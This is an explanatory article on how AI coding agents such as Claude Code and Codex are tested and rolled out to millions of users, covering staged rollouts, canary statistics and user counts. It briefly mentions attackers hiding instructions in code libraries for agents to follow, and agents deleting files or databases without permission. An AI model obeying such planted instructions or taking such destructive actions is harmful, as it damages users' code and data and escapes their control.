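# Speed and care in releasing AI coding products to large paying user bases

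## What is being released, to how many people, and how does it reach them?

AI coding products are programs that write, edit and test software on a user's instructions. The best known are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, the code editor Cursor, GitHub Copilot from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and Gemini CLI from Google. Early products mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. A 2021 OpenAI model, also named Codex, powered the first GitHub Copilot, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Codex's history.

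The leading products are now coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit files, run commands and carry out programming tasks over many steps. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. OpenAI followed in April with a limited version of the current Codex, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of usage data on its own product. The companies keep changing these agents daily or weekly while millions of people use them for paid work. How much care a change needs depends partly on which part of the product it affects and how many people get it at once.

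### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer opens a terminal, the text window for giving a computer commands, and types that the login test fails and needs fixing. The message goes first to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and shows its work to the user. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, says in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) that "the agent is composed of the model, and then the harness", and that very little in it is specific to coding.

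The harness sends the model much more than the programmer's sentence. It puts the system prompt first, a set of standing instructions included with every request, such as how long an answer should be or when to ask before deleting a file. It also sends descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation, and a number of settings. One of these settings is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers and so trades speed and cost against quality. A default is the setting a user gets without choosing one. Many people never open the settings menu, so a new default can change the product for most users.

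This bundle goes to the company's API (application programming interface), which receives programs' requests to the model. The API checks the account and its usage limits. It also checks that the bundle fits the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. Software then distributes requests among the serving machines, which are data-centre computers with AI chips. These machines run the model, a huge file of numbers fixed by training, to produce a reply one token at a time.

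The model's first reply is probably an instruction to run the login test rather than a fix. The harness checks whether the user has permitted such commands, runs the test on the programmer's computer and sends the output back to the model along with everything that came before. A single task can repeat this loop dozens of times, so a fault that spoils one reply in a hundred may spoil a much larger share of finished tasks.

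Any of the layers can change while the others stay the same.

| Layer | Where it usually sits | A possible change | What the user has to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's computer, or the company's servers for a cloud agent | The agent reads long files only in part | A new version; nothing for a cloud agent |
| System prompt | Inside the harness, or on the company's servers | An instruction to answer more briefly | A new version, or nothing |
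| Default settings | Inside the harness, or on the company's servers | Lower reasoning effort | A new version, or nothing |
| API | The company's servers | A smaller context window | Nothing |
| Serving machines | Data centres | Faster software, different chips | Nothing |
| Model | Data centres | A new model behind the same menu entry | Nothing |

Three days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, Sottiaux listed several changes to Codex that did not involve a new model, the Chinese financial journalist 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Engineers had made serving more efficient, which gave each subscriber about 10% more capacity. They had cut the context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 because the larger one had caused unexpected charges, and had withdrawn an experimental reasoning setting known internally as "juice". A programmer who tried the same task before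 and after the changes could have got different results from a model with the same name.

Sottiaux's team rewrote the core of the Codex harness, the part that reads files and runs commands, and separated it from the terminal window, according to 机器之心. The same core could then run in a code editor, a desktop app, the cloud or ChatGPT, OpenAI's general chatbot. Engineers don't have to build everything four times, but a bad change to the core can reach users through all four. The potential audience grew again in July 2026, when the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app.

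### From a changed line to every user

Suppose a company has five million weekly users, and its engineers notice that having the agent read long files in full costs a lot of money. They write a new rule that the agent reads the first 500 lines and continues only if something there points further down. This usually works, but sometimes the function the agent needs is at line 800, so the agent never finds it and writes a second copy. The new rule has caused a regression, meaning that something that worked before now works worse.

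An eval, which is a repeatable test of a model or product on a fixed set of tasks, might reveal the fault. The engineers run the old rule and the new one on the same 200 tasks, but the scores match because the files in those tasks happen to be short. The next check is dogfooding, in which the company's own staff use the product before or alongside customers. They may also miss the fault if their code is tidier than the customers' code. Something similar happened with the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, launched in May 2025. Staff liked it, but outside developers mostly did not take it up. 机器之心 explains that the standardised computers inside OpenAI had hidden how many hours an outsider would spend rebuilding their own set-up in the cloud.

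With automatic updates, the program on the user's computer periodically checks for a new version, downloads it and switches to it, often at the next start and without asking. If the new rule is part of that version, everyone who updates gets it. Engineers can also put the rule behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a behaviour on or off for chosen users without a new installation. For example, they ship both reading rules on Monday with the new one switched off, then turn it on from their servers on Wednesday for whichever users they choose. Those users' version number does not change when the new rule is turned on.

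The flag lets the company carry out a staged rollout, releasing the change to a growing share of users with checks between the steps. Perhaps 1% get the new rule first, then 10%, then half, then all. The first 50,000 people are called the canary group. The engineers compare them with users who still have the old rule, to see whether they undo the agent's edits more often or abandon more tasks. A soak period, the fixed time for which a change runs with a limited group before it goes further, gives slow faults a chance to appear. The duplicate function is a slow fault because it does no damage until somebody corrects one copy and leaves the other.

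Users can partly sort themselves by choosing a release channel, which is a stream of versions. A nightly channel carries whatever the engineers finished that day, a preview channel carries the next planned release, and a stable channel carries versions that other people have already used for a while. Nightly users are volunteers, probably more expert and more forgiving than the average customer, so a lack of complaints from them is weak evidence that a version is good. A channel controls only the installed program, so someone on the stable channel still gets a new model or a smaller context window on the day the company changes its servers.

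When complaints about duplicate functions arrive, the company does a rollback, which returns users to the earlier version or setting. With a flag, this can take minutes. Without one, engineers have to publish a corrected version and wait for five million computers to fetch it, and anyone who has turned off automatic updates keeps the fault until they update manually. Neither method removes the duplicates from customers' code. Exposure is the number of users or sessions that encounter a fault before the company removes it. Here it is at most 50,000 people if the canary comparison caught the problem, and up to five million if the company skipped the stages. The company may then publish a postmortem, a written account of the failure, its causes and the changes that followed.

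### How many people use them

OpenAI has announced Codex user counts often enough to make the product's growth easy to follow, at least until July 2026. In February, Codex had about a million weekly users. 董 cites Sottiaux for a figure below one million, while podcast notes published on 18 February by Every, a technology publication, give one above. Both may be right for different weeks, since the count was growing so fast. OpenAI told Kahn that the count had reached 1.6 million by early March, more than triple the level before a new model came out in early February.

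OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* reported three million weekly active Codex users in April, and Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* reported four million two weeks later, still in April. On 2 June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than five million. About a fifth of these users were "knowledge workers", OpenAI's term for users whose work is mainly something other than software development.

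On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and began counting its users together with those of Codex. The milestones of six, seven, eight and nine million that followed within a week are for the two products combined. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) criticized OpenAI at the time for not saying what period "active" covered or what a person had to do to be counted. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) describes the ten million of 21 July as weekly users of both products and as an unaudited company estimate. The same article confuses the two counts when it attributes the six and eight million to Codex alone.

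The same confusion arose again in August. Sottiaux announced 20 million active users of Codex, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), but CNBC had seen internal OpenAI data that gave about the same number for coding and work agents together. It is safer to treat the 20 million as the combined count. 虎嗅网 also quotes a data tracker, TickerTrends, that had Codex growing by 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August. OpenAI's combined count rose from seven million to ten million in little more than the first of those weeks, so TickerTrends must have been measuring something else.

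IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that the combined figure was over 35 million at OpenAI's developer conference at the end of September. By mid-October it was over 40 million, according to 机器之心, citing Every. The last figure for Codex alone is five million, from early June, and some of the later growth came from people who make slide decks, so it would be wrong to conclude that Codex had forty times as many programmers in October as in February.

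Not all of these people pay. OpenAI opened Codex to its Free plan and its cheap Go plan around the launch of the macOS app, according to a graph of user growth by Johnston and colleagues. The company's totals for paying customers cover everything it sells. On 27 February it reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and over nine million paying business users, according to CalcSnippets' *OpenAI's 900 Million Weekly Users and 1.6M Codex Users*. Codex had 1.6 million weekly users at that point, about 3% of the paying total even if all of them had paid plans. The figure of 2.5 million businesses in OpenAI's *The work now within reach* also covers all products.

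Claude Code's revenue is better documented than its number of users. 虎嗅网 puts its annualised revenue (the current rate of income projected over a year) at about $2.5 billion in February 2026, over $6 billion at the end of March, over $10 billion at the end of April and over $14 billion in June. These figures can't be converted into a number of people because customers spend such different amounts. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from that filing that Anthropic has 11,900 customers spending over $100,000, and that enterprise users who do not write code average under $75 a month. At $75 a month, it takes about 111 such users to bring in $100,000 a year. Both of the filing's figures cover Anthropic's wider business, so neither gives the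 number of people using Claude Code.

Counting users also understates how much work a fault can affect, so sessions are often a better measure of exposure. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who hand over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026.

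### What customers pay for and what they control

Individual subscribers pay a flat monthly price for a usage allowance, and the company sets its size. 字母榜 reports that in July 2026 OpenAI suspended the five-hour usage limit on its Plus, Business and Pro plans and reset everyone's allowance as the user count passed successive millions. Subscribers can delay an update to the installed program, or choose a slower channel if the product has one, but they can't control the layers on the company's servers.

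API customers pay by the token and usually use their own harness and system prompt. Anthropic sells this access as the Claude Platform, separately from Claude Code, so a bad change to Claude Code's harness doesn't affect them. They name the model they want in each request, often a dated version that stays available until the company retires it. They then have to switch models, and Rijo lists retired models and changing usage limits among the risks to customers in Anthropic's filing. Some API customers make coding products themselves, such as Cursor, which OpenAI counts as a customer. When a Cursor user works with an OpenAI model, either company can change how the product responds, and each has its own release schedule.

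Enterprises buy accounts for their staff, pay for usage, or both. They have also adopted agents most widely. In the 28 days before 11 June 2026, 17.3% of active users on OpenAI's Business and Enterprise plans used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% on individual plans, Johnston and colleagues report. With ChatGPT Work, administrators on Enterprise and Edu plans can cap spending, restrict the agent's tools and review its activity, according to The Next Web. To control when the product changes, a company's IT department can block automatic updates and distribute a version it has tested. This keeps the installed harness fixed, but the model, the serving machines and any settings the program fetches from outside can still change.

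## Should a larger user base make a developer more cautious?

When more people use a coding agent, a fault does more total damage, but an improvement also does more good, and each extra day of testing delays it for more people. So it isn't obvious that a company with ten million users should test a change for longer than one with ten thousand. The illustrative model below uses made-up numbers to separate the considerations that grow with the user base from those that don't.

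### How long to test before a release

Suppose a company tests a change for t days and then releases it to all N of its users at once. Testing costs the company c(t) for engineers and computing. The released change carries an expected harm of h(t) per user, which falls with t because the engineers find and remove faults. Each user also loses an amount d for every day of delay, since a useful change is worth something from the day it arrives. The total cost is

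c(t) + N[h(t) + d·t]

The company should stop when a further day of testing would cost as much as it saves. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero and dividing by N gives

−h′(t) = d + c′(t)/N

The left side is the harm per user that one more day of testing would remove. The right side is the loss per user from waiting that day, d, plus a share of the testing bill. As the number of users, N, grows, that share shrinks, so the company should test for longer. But d does not shrink, so however many users there are, testing should end once another day removes less harm per user than the user loses by waiting.

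For example, suppose an untested change would cause an expected $2 of harm per user, and testing halves the remaining harm about every 1.4 days, so that h(t) = 2e^(−0.5t). Testing costs $20,000 a day, and each day of delay costs each user five cents.

| Users | Best testing time |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None |
| 100,000 | 2.8 days |
| 1 million | 5.3 days |
| 10 million | 5.9 days |
| Any larger number | At most 6.0 days |

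The company with 10,000 users should release at once, because a day of testing would cost it $2 per user and remove less than $1 of harm. Growing from 100,000 users to a million justifies another two and a half days of testing, but growing from a million to ten million justifies only 14 more hours. The longest testing time justified for any number of users depends heavily on what the change is worth. It falls to 1.4 days for an urgent repair worth 50 cents a day to each user, and rises to 9.2 days for a cosmetic change worth one cent a day.

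Software researchers have used curves like this since the late 1970s. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes how Goel and Okumoto weighed the cost of testing and late delivery against the higher cost of repairing faults in use. Their calculation also favours skipping testing if testing or delay is expensive enough. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, reviewed the work that followed and found that much of it minimises maintenance costs without considering demand for the software, so those calculations leave out the number of users.

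### Harm that grows faster than the user base

The ceiling exists because the model multiplies an average harm by N. This is reasonable when an agent spoils an afternoon's work for scattered customers, but it fails when many customers' systems break down together and make each other's problems worse. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airports, banks and hospitals. VWO's *A Product Team Guide to Safe Feature Releases Using Progressive Rollouts* puts the worldwide cost above $10 billion, or roughly $1,200 per machine. VWO sells website-testing software and has a commercial interest in blaming the lack of a staged rollout, but the figure suggests why the average is misleading, since one crashed computer rarely costs $1,200 when the others around it still work.

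If the harm per user rises in proportion to a growing function g(N), the condition becomes −h′(t) = [d + c′(t)/N] / g(N). The right side keeps falling towards zero, so there is no ceiling on testing time. In the example, every doubling of the harm per user adds 1.4 days of testing. A coding agent could cause correlated harm by writing the same security hole into thousands of companies' software in the same week.

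Attackers are another reason for harm per user to rise as the user base grows. Working out how to hide instructions in a code library, so that an agent reads and follows them, takes about the same effort whether the agent has ten thousand users or ten million. The possible reward is much larger with ten million, so a more popular product probably attracts more attempts.

Irreversible harm gives waiting a value that h and d leave out, at least if the company expects to learn something in the meantime. A company that waits can still release later, but it can't recover a customer's only copy of a database once its agent has deleted it. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to testing changes on a small part of a service's traffic, measures risk mainly by failed requests and, according to a footnote, does not cover the impact of incidents such as data leaks.

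### Rivals and repairs

Competition pushes developers to test less. If users can switch to another company's agent, the developer loses customers with each day of delay, and customers also go without a useful feature. In the example, raising d from five cents to 20 cents lowers the ceiling from six days to 3.2. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models software release by comparing a monopolist with two competing firms. The firm whose product customers value more always releases earlier than the monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm makes up for them by releasing sooner and spending more on patches. Customers aren't necessarily worse off, since the monopolist in this model releases later than is best for society.

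The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* also contradicts the result that care rises with the number of users. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for ten million, so the cost per customer of fixing bugs after release falls as the market grows. A vendor in a larger market therefore has an incentive to release a buggier product early and fix it later.

Users also help find faults, and August and Niculescu assume that more users find them faster. Suppose each user of a faulty version has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of reporting the fault. On average, the company learns of it after 1,000 user-days, whether that means 1,000 users for a day or five million users for 17 seconds. The harm done before discovery is the same at any scale, but the loss from delay still grows with the number of users, so the larger company should release sooner.

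I would be a mistake to apply this to every fault.

If the company takes six hours to distribute a fix, five million users accumulate another 1.25 million user-days of exposure, which makes the first thousand irrelevant. Users also can't report what they don't notice, such as a duplicate function or a security hole in generated code. A large user base is a reason to release quickly mainly when faults are obvious and the company can reverse them within minutes. Even then, August and Niculescu found cases in which a higher rate of customer reports makes it better to delay the release.

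### What payment changes

Paying users tend to have higher values of both h and d. Someone who earns a living with a coding agent loses more when it breaks than someone trying out a free plan, and also gains more from an improvement. If both values rise by the same factor, the ceiling stays the same and the company moves closer to it, as if it had more users. In the example, a million users with five times as much at stake justify 5.8 days of testing, the same as five million ordinary users.

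Paying users raise the ceiling only if their potential losses grow more than their potential gains. This is plausible for people who have built a working routine around the product. A new feature may save them a few minutes, while an unexpected change in the agent's behaviour can waste a day of their time. A company that retests every version before giving it to staff may prefer fewer changes, so d may be negative for some paying users.

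The developer doesn't bear all of this harm. Under a flat subscription, its revenue stays the same until customers cancel. If customers pay by the token, a fault that makes the agent repeat its work can increase their bills. A developer that counts only its own costs will therefore tend to test less than the model implies it should, unless refunds, cancellations or contracts make it bear the harm.

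Making a developer pay for more of the damage its defects cause may not delay its releases. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) compares vendors whose customers run the software themselves with vendors who run it on their own servers. The second group bears a larger share of the cost of defects, but in the paper's model their best strategy is to release earlier, with more defects, and to fix a smaller share of them.

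### Finding a fault with a small share of users

So far the model has covered only testing before release. In a staged rollout, early users are part of the test, and a large user base is a clear advantage because the number of sessions needed to detect a given fault hardly depends on the company's total.

Suppose an agent normally completes 80% of its tasks and a new version completes 77%. The company compares a canary group with an equally large control group, which keeps the old version. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real fall (80% power). The standard formula for the number of sessions per group is

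n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives about 2,940 sessions per group. They are 29% of a day's traffic for a company with 10,000 sessions a day, but only 0.03% for one with 10 million. If both companies used a 1% canary group, the smaller would wait 29 days for its answer and the larger 42 minutes.

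The test causes about 88 extra failed tasks at either company, which is 3% of 2,940 tasks. Releasing the bad version to everyone for a day would cause 300 extra failures at the smaller company and 300,000 at the larger. The same test therefore prevents a thousand times as much harm at the larger company, which has little excuse for skipping it.

Google's guidance on canary releases says the damage from a faulty version is proportional to the share of traffic it receives. If a new version fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, an extra 1% of all requests fail. Google also notes that a service with more requests needs less time to collect a representative sample. But engineers have to measure the canary group, which receives the new version, separately, because a 1% error rate across the whole service can look like ordinary noise.

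*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The company sets a maximum total loss and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. After each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to calculate the largest next group that stays within both limits. In a simple example, suppose a company will risk 100 spoiled sessions at the first stage, and the worst fault it considers plausible would spoil one session in five. It can start with 500 sessions, which is 5% of a day's traffic at the smaller company and 0.005% at the larger.

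A small group isn't always the cautious choice, though. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that experiments at LinkedIn typically went through four stages of about six days each. In their example, a change reduces revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks is not enough to detect the loss, but testing it on 50% for two days is. The longer test also loses more revenue, since it exposes the equivalent of all users for 1.4 days instead of one. They recommend using small groups to rule out serious damage, then moving quickly to half of all users to measure the effect precisely.

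The choice of users matters as well as their number. In *Safe Velocity*, Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) studied releases at Microsoft, where several of them worked. In an ordinary staged rollout, engineers watch whether crashes or loading times get worse after a release. Since these measures also vary with weekdays and holidays, the method reliably detects only changes of perhaps 10% or more. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions at the same time can often reveal changes of less than 1%. Volunteers on an early release channel can't replace a random sample, since they may not include the people a fault affects.

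### Faults that affect few sessions

The figure of 2,940 applies only if the fault affects every session equally. If success instead falls from 80% to 77% in only 1% of sessions, perhaps those with very long files, overall success falls from 80% to 79.97%. Detecting this takes about 28 million sessions per group, because the number required roughly quadruples each time the difference halves.

If engineers can single out the affected kind of session, they need only 2,940 of them in each group. About 294,000 sessions of all kinds will contain that many. Claude Code had a real bug hidden in a subgroup like this, stale sessions, which users leave idle and later resume.

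| What the company wants to know | Sessions per group | At 10,000 sessions a day | At 10 million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has success fallen by three points in all sessions? | 2,940 | 29% of a day's traffic | 0.03% |
| Has it fallen by three points in a known 1% of sessions? | 294,000 | 29 days of all traffic | 2.9% |
| Has it fallen by three points in an unknown 1% of sessions? | 28 million | Over seven years of all traffic | 2.8 days of all traffic |

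Narrow effects are common. Xu and colleagues report that 60% of LinkedIn's experiments affected fewer than 10% of active users. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) describes large online services as "data-rich but information-poor", because each observation contains so little information.

Companies also have no reliable record of whether a coding agent succeeded. Unlike a web server, which returns an error code when a request fails, an agent can write a plausible but wrong function without returning an error. The company therefore has to rely on indirect signs, such as users undoing edits. If these signs reveal only one percentage point of a three-point fall in the success rate, each group needs about 25,600 sessions instead of 2,940 to detect it.

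### Failures that should almost never happen

A company that has not yet seen a destructive failure, such as deleting files without permission, can still estimate how often one could happen. If the probability per session is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, known as the rule of three. To be 95% confident that the failure happens in fewer than one session in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 sessions without one. The smaller company would need all its traffic for 30 days to reach that number, while the larger company would need 3% of one day's traffic.

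But a rate of one in 100,000 would still allow 100 destructive failures a day at 10 million sessions a day. If the larger company wants to average no more than one a day, it has to rule out any rate above one in 10 million, which takes 30 million clean sessions, or three days of all its traffic. A company of any size needs the same three days to establish a limit of one failure a day, so scale gives no advantage when the company cares about the number of failures rather than the rate.

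Tests before release have even less chance of finding such failures. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any one session has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 sessions, but will almost certainly appear within a day with 10 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Anthropic researchers, presents a way to get more information from small tests. For each test prompt, the researchers measured the probability, however small, that the model would produce a particular bad answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of prompts, so they fitted a curve to the top ten and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

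In one study's misuse tests, forecasts based on 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the worst case among 90,000 prompts 86% of the time. Such forecasts help a developer decide whether a behaviour needs more work before release. However, the developer has to know which behaviour to look for, and the test prompts have to resemble the ones users will send.

These sample sizes assume that sessions are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about another. Sessions are rarely fully independent, because one customer's sessions share the same code, computer and habits. If each customer contributes ten sessions, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the company needs about 10,900 sessions per group instead of 2,940. The rule of three also assumes that the company notices every destructive failure. If it notices only half, it needs twice as many sessions with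 no observed failure.

Li and colleagues assume that one person's result does not depend on which version another person has. This assumption fails when two programmers share a project and one has a faulty agent, because the other programmer's agent, in the control group, has to work with the resulting code. The fault then lowers success in both groups, so the comparison underestimates its effect. Assigning each team a single version reduces the problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

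### Checking the results as they arrive

An ordinary significance test set at 5% keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% only if engineers run it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Engineers want to watch a canary group continuously and stop the release at the first sign of trouble, but each additional check raises the overall risk that a chance result will cause a false alarm.

In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) measured how repeated checking affects false alarms at Netflix. They simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two common tests, each with a nominal error rate of 5%, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. A sequential test, which accounts for repeated checking, raised none.

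The sequential test does this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With 1,000 observations in a group, the paper's formulas give a margin of error about twice that of a one-time test, and matching the one-time margin would take roughly four times as much data. This can mean a longer wait to detect a small fault, but a serious one triggers the alarm early. In a real Netflix canary test, the method took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. The company's previous approach would have needed 30 minutes or more, according to Lindon and colleagues. They all worked at Netflix and left some scales off their graphs for confidentiality.

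Their method for counting events assumes a steady rate, which is reasonable for a test lasting seconds but less so for one lasting days. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) provides a sequential test for errors whose rate changes over time, which would suit a coding agent whose traffic rises every weekday morning.

Ten million users can supply enough sessions for a comparison within minutes, but more data can't reveal a fault before it has had any effect. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a new version with half of users for at least a week, partly because heavy users dominate the results of a single day. Google advises that a canary test of a system that runs long jobs should last at least as long as one job. A coding agent's task may run for hours, and a duplicate function may cause no trouble for weeks.

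Google recommends running only one canary test at a time, because overlapping tests make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. A company that follows this advice and releases daily has at most a day to test each release this way. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reports that Microsoft's search engine Bing, by contrast, ran more than 200 experiments at once, many with millions of users, and relied more on automatic alerts than on heavy testing beforehand. The system also warned engineers when two experiments appeared to affect each other.

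## How do the main developers test and release their coding products?

Anthropic releases a new version of Claude Code on most weekdays, which leaves little time to try each version on a small share of customers before the next one is ready. It does much of its testing earlier, on its own staff, as OpenAI does with Codex. Most of what outsiders know about these practices comes from talks and interviews by the people who build the products. They know the work best, but they also want to impress customers and recruits, and they describe what their teams aim to do, which may differ from what they do in a busy week.

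### Claude Code from prototype to release

A feature usually begins as a prototype that one engineer builds in hours. *How Claude Code is built* (Gergely, 2025) reports that in 2025 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, spent two days making about 20 versions of the to-do list that shows users the agent's progress. Most prototypes go no further. The notes to *Inside Claude Code*, an early 2026 interview with the engineer Thariq Shihipar, put the failure rate at 90% and describe the engineer's own judgment as the first filter.

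A prototype that survives goes to Anthropic's staff. Every time an engineer changed Claude Code in 2025, the team published a new internal version, which everyone at the company used. Gergely counted 60 to 100 of these internal releases a day from around a dozen engineers, who each made about five pull requests a day. (A pull request is a proposed code change that people or software can review before it joins the main version.) In *Shipping like Claude Code*, Luca restated this as about five releases per engineer per day. These figures count builds for staff, while customers received about one new version a day.

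By those numbers, each public version contained dozens of changes. If a canary test showed that the new version was worse, the engineers would still have to find out which change was responsible, unless they had put the risky ones behind separate feature flags.

Adam Wolff, another engineer on the team, gave a similar account in *Engineering at AI Speed* at the QCon San Francisco conference in November 2025. He said the team released continuously to staff and tried to release to customers every weekday. Public releases have stayed near that pace. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) covers versions 2.1.158 to 2.1.165, and Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects release notes from many companies, first recorded 2.1.335 on 3 December.

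In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview published in July 2026, product manager Cat Wu said that features go first to everyone at Anthropic and to some early customers. Before general release, a feature has to reach a set number of active users and a set level of retention (the share of people who keep using it). Wu did not say what either threshold was. This stage can last for months. For example, staff had auto mode, which lets the agent act without asking for permission each time, from January 2026, and the public got it on 24 March.

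Wolff had given different advice eight months earlier, telling engineers to "just ship everything, and then edit later". He may have been exaggerating for a conference audience, or the team may have become more selective as the product grew. His example of editing later was an attempt to store users' saved conversations in SQLite, a small, widely used database, instead of text files that were working well enough. The first version broke his colleagues' set-ups, so he withdrew it, fixed it and put it back the same day. Less than a week later, customers were complaining on GitHub that Claude Code would not start. SQLite needed a component built for each type of computer, and on some machines the installer could not find one. Wolff made the feature optional, then removed it about two weeks after its release.

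A team that works this way has a strong need to undo releases quickly. Wolff recommended feature flags for experiments and a distribution system that lets the team withdraw a bad version, ideally by moving a pointer back to the last good one. The team also relies on hearing about problems directly. According to Shihipar, it has no quality-assurance department, and engineers read the bug reports on GitHub themselves.

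Customers can partly control when they get updates. Anthropic offers a "latest" channel, which is the default, and a "stable" channel that typically runs about a week behind and skips versions with major regressions. The delay gives other customers time to report faults before stable users get a version, but it doesn't protect against faults that take longer to surface. Since June 2026, companies that manage Claude Code for their staff have been able to require a version from an approved range. Anthropic's release notes also list a setting that stops the program from fetching feature flags, so that every flag keeps its built-in value. An IT department that uses both controls can keep the installed harness almost entirely unchanged while it tests a version, but it can't do the same for the layers on Anthropic's servers.

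In April 2026 Anthropic announced changes to this process after three faults passed both its evals and its staff testing. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company promised to have more staff use exactly the same builds as the public, to run a broader set of evals on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to add soak periods and gradual rollouts. The promise of gradual rollouts suggests that at least some changes had previously gone to all customers at once. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* was Anthropic's second detailed account of this kind. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, appeared in September 2025 and covered faults in its serving infrastructure.

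### Codex from specification to release

*How OpenAI's Codex Team Builds with Codex* (Yang, 2026) reports that the team writes a specification of about ten bullet points before it starts building. The team sets concrete milestones up to eight weeks ahead and keeps a long-term view of where models are going. It avoids planning six to twelve months ahead because those plans keep going out of date.

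According to Ojstersek's *How OpenAI's Codex Team Works and Leverages AI* (2026), about 40 people worked on Codex in February 2026, with a single product manager. Two or three of them typically build a feature, though sometimes one engineer does everything from the plan to the public announcement and then handles the feedback. This saves a lot of coordination, but fewer colleagues know a feature well enough to notice a bad assumption in it.

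*How Codex is built* (Gergely, 2026) reports that the Codex team released up to three or four internal versions a day and a public one every few days. Claude Code's team made 60 to 100 internal releases a day, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's team made a new package for every change, while a Codex version could contain many changes. Public releases are easier to compare, and Claude Code's were somewhat more frequent.

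Before a release, the team may hold a "bug bash", in which everyone tries to break the product at the same time. Ojstersek reports that staff logged more than 100 issues with the app in a one-hour bug bash, while the product manager used Codex to sort them and assign them to engineers. The team fixed most of them within 24 hours. That is fast, but finding so many issues in an hour suggests that a second hour of testing would have been worthwhile.

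OpenAI released the Codex desktop app in early February 2026, after its own staff had adopted it. In Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, Andrew Ambrosino, who led the app's development, says the team was unsure whether it would ever release it. The team wanted colleagues to choose the app voluntarily, and Sottiaux says OpenAI decided to release it only once it had become very popular inside the company. Ambrosino later argued that the app would have failed if OpenAI had launched it in November 2025, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *OpenAI Codex lead on the new shape of product work*.

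OpenAI has also released a change in stages, starting with one model. By February 2026 it had rewritten the connection between Codex and its servers, which cut the delay in each exchange by 30 to 40%. Sottiaux told Every that the new connection was already the default for a very fast model then in preview, and that other models would get it later. Like other volunteers, people who try a preview model are probably forgiving but unrepresentative. A fast model also puts a different load on the connection than a slow one does, so the new connection could work well for the preview model and still cause problems for others.

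OpenAI uses evals to help decide what to put in a system prompt. In guidance for GPT-5.6 that Willison quotes, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent evals and cut costs by 33 to 67%. The guidance gives no sample size, so it is hard to know how small a difference those evals could detect.

Codex is easier than Claude Code to inspect from outside. Its terminal version is open source, and the public code includes the system prompt. In Software Engineering Daily (2026), designer Ed Bayes recalls someone announcing on social media that they had obtained a leaked copy of the prompt, which was already public. Users can look up when an instruction changed, and the team prioritizes the requests that get the most votes on GitHub. To read Claude Code's prompts, Willison has to intercept its network traffic, and he asked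 Wu to publish them. Users can't see changes on either company's servers.

The programming language affects release risk too. Claude Code used TypeScript, partly because Claude writes it well. The Codex team chose Rust, partly so that it could rely on very few third-party packages and read through them carefully. Wolff's trouble with SQLite came from the kind of package the Codex team wanted to avoid.

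### Automated review as a release gate

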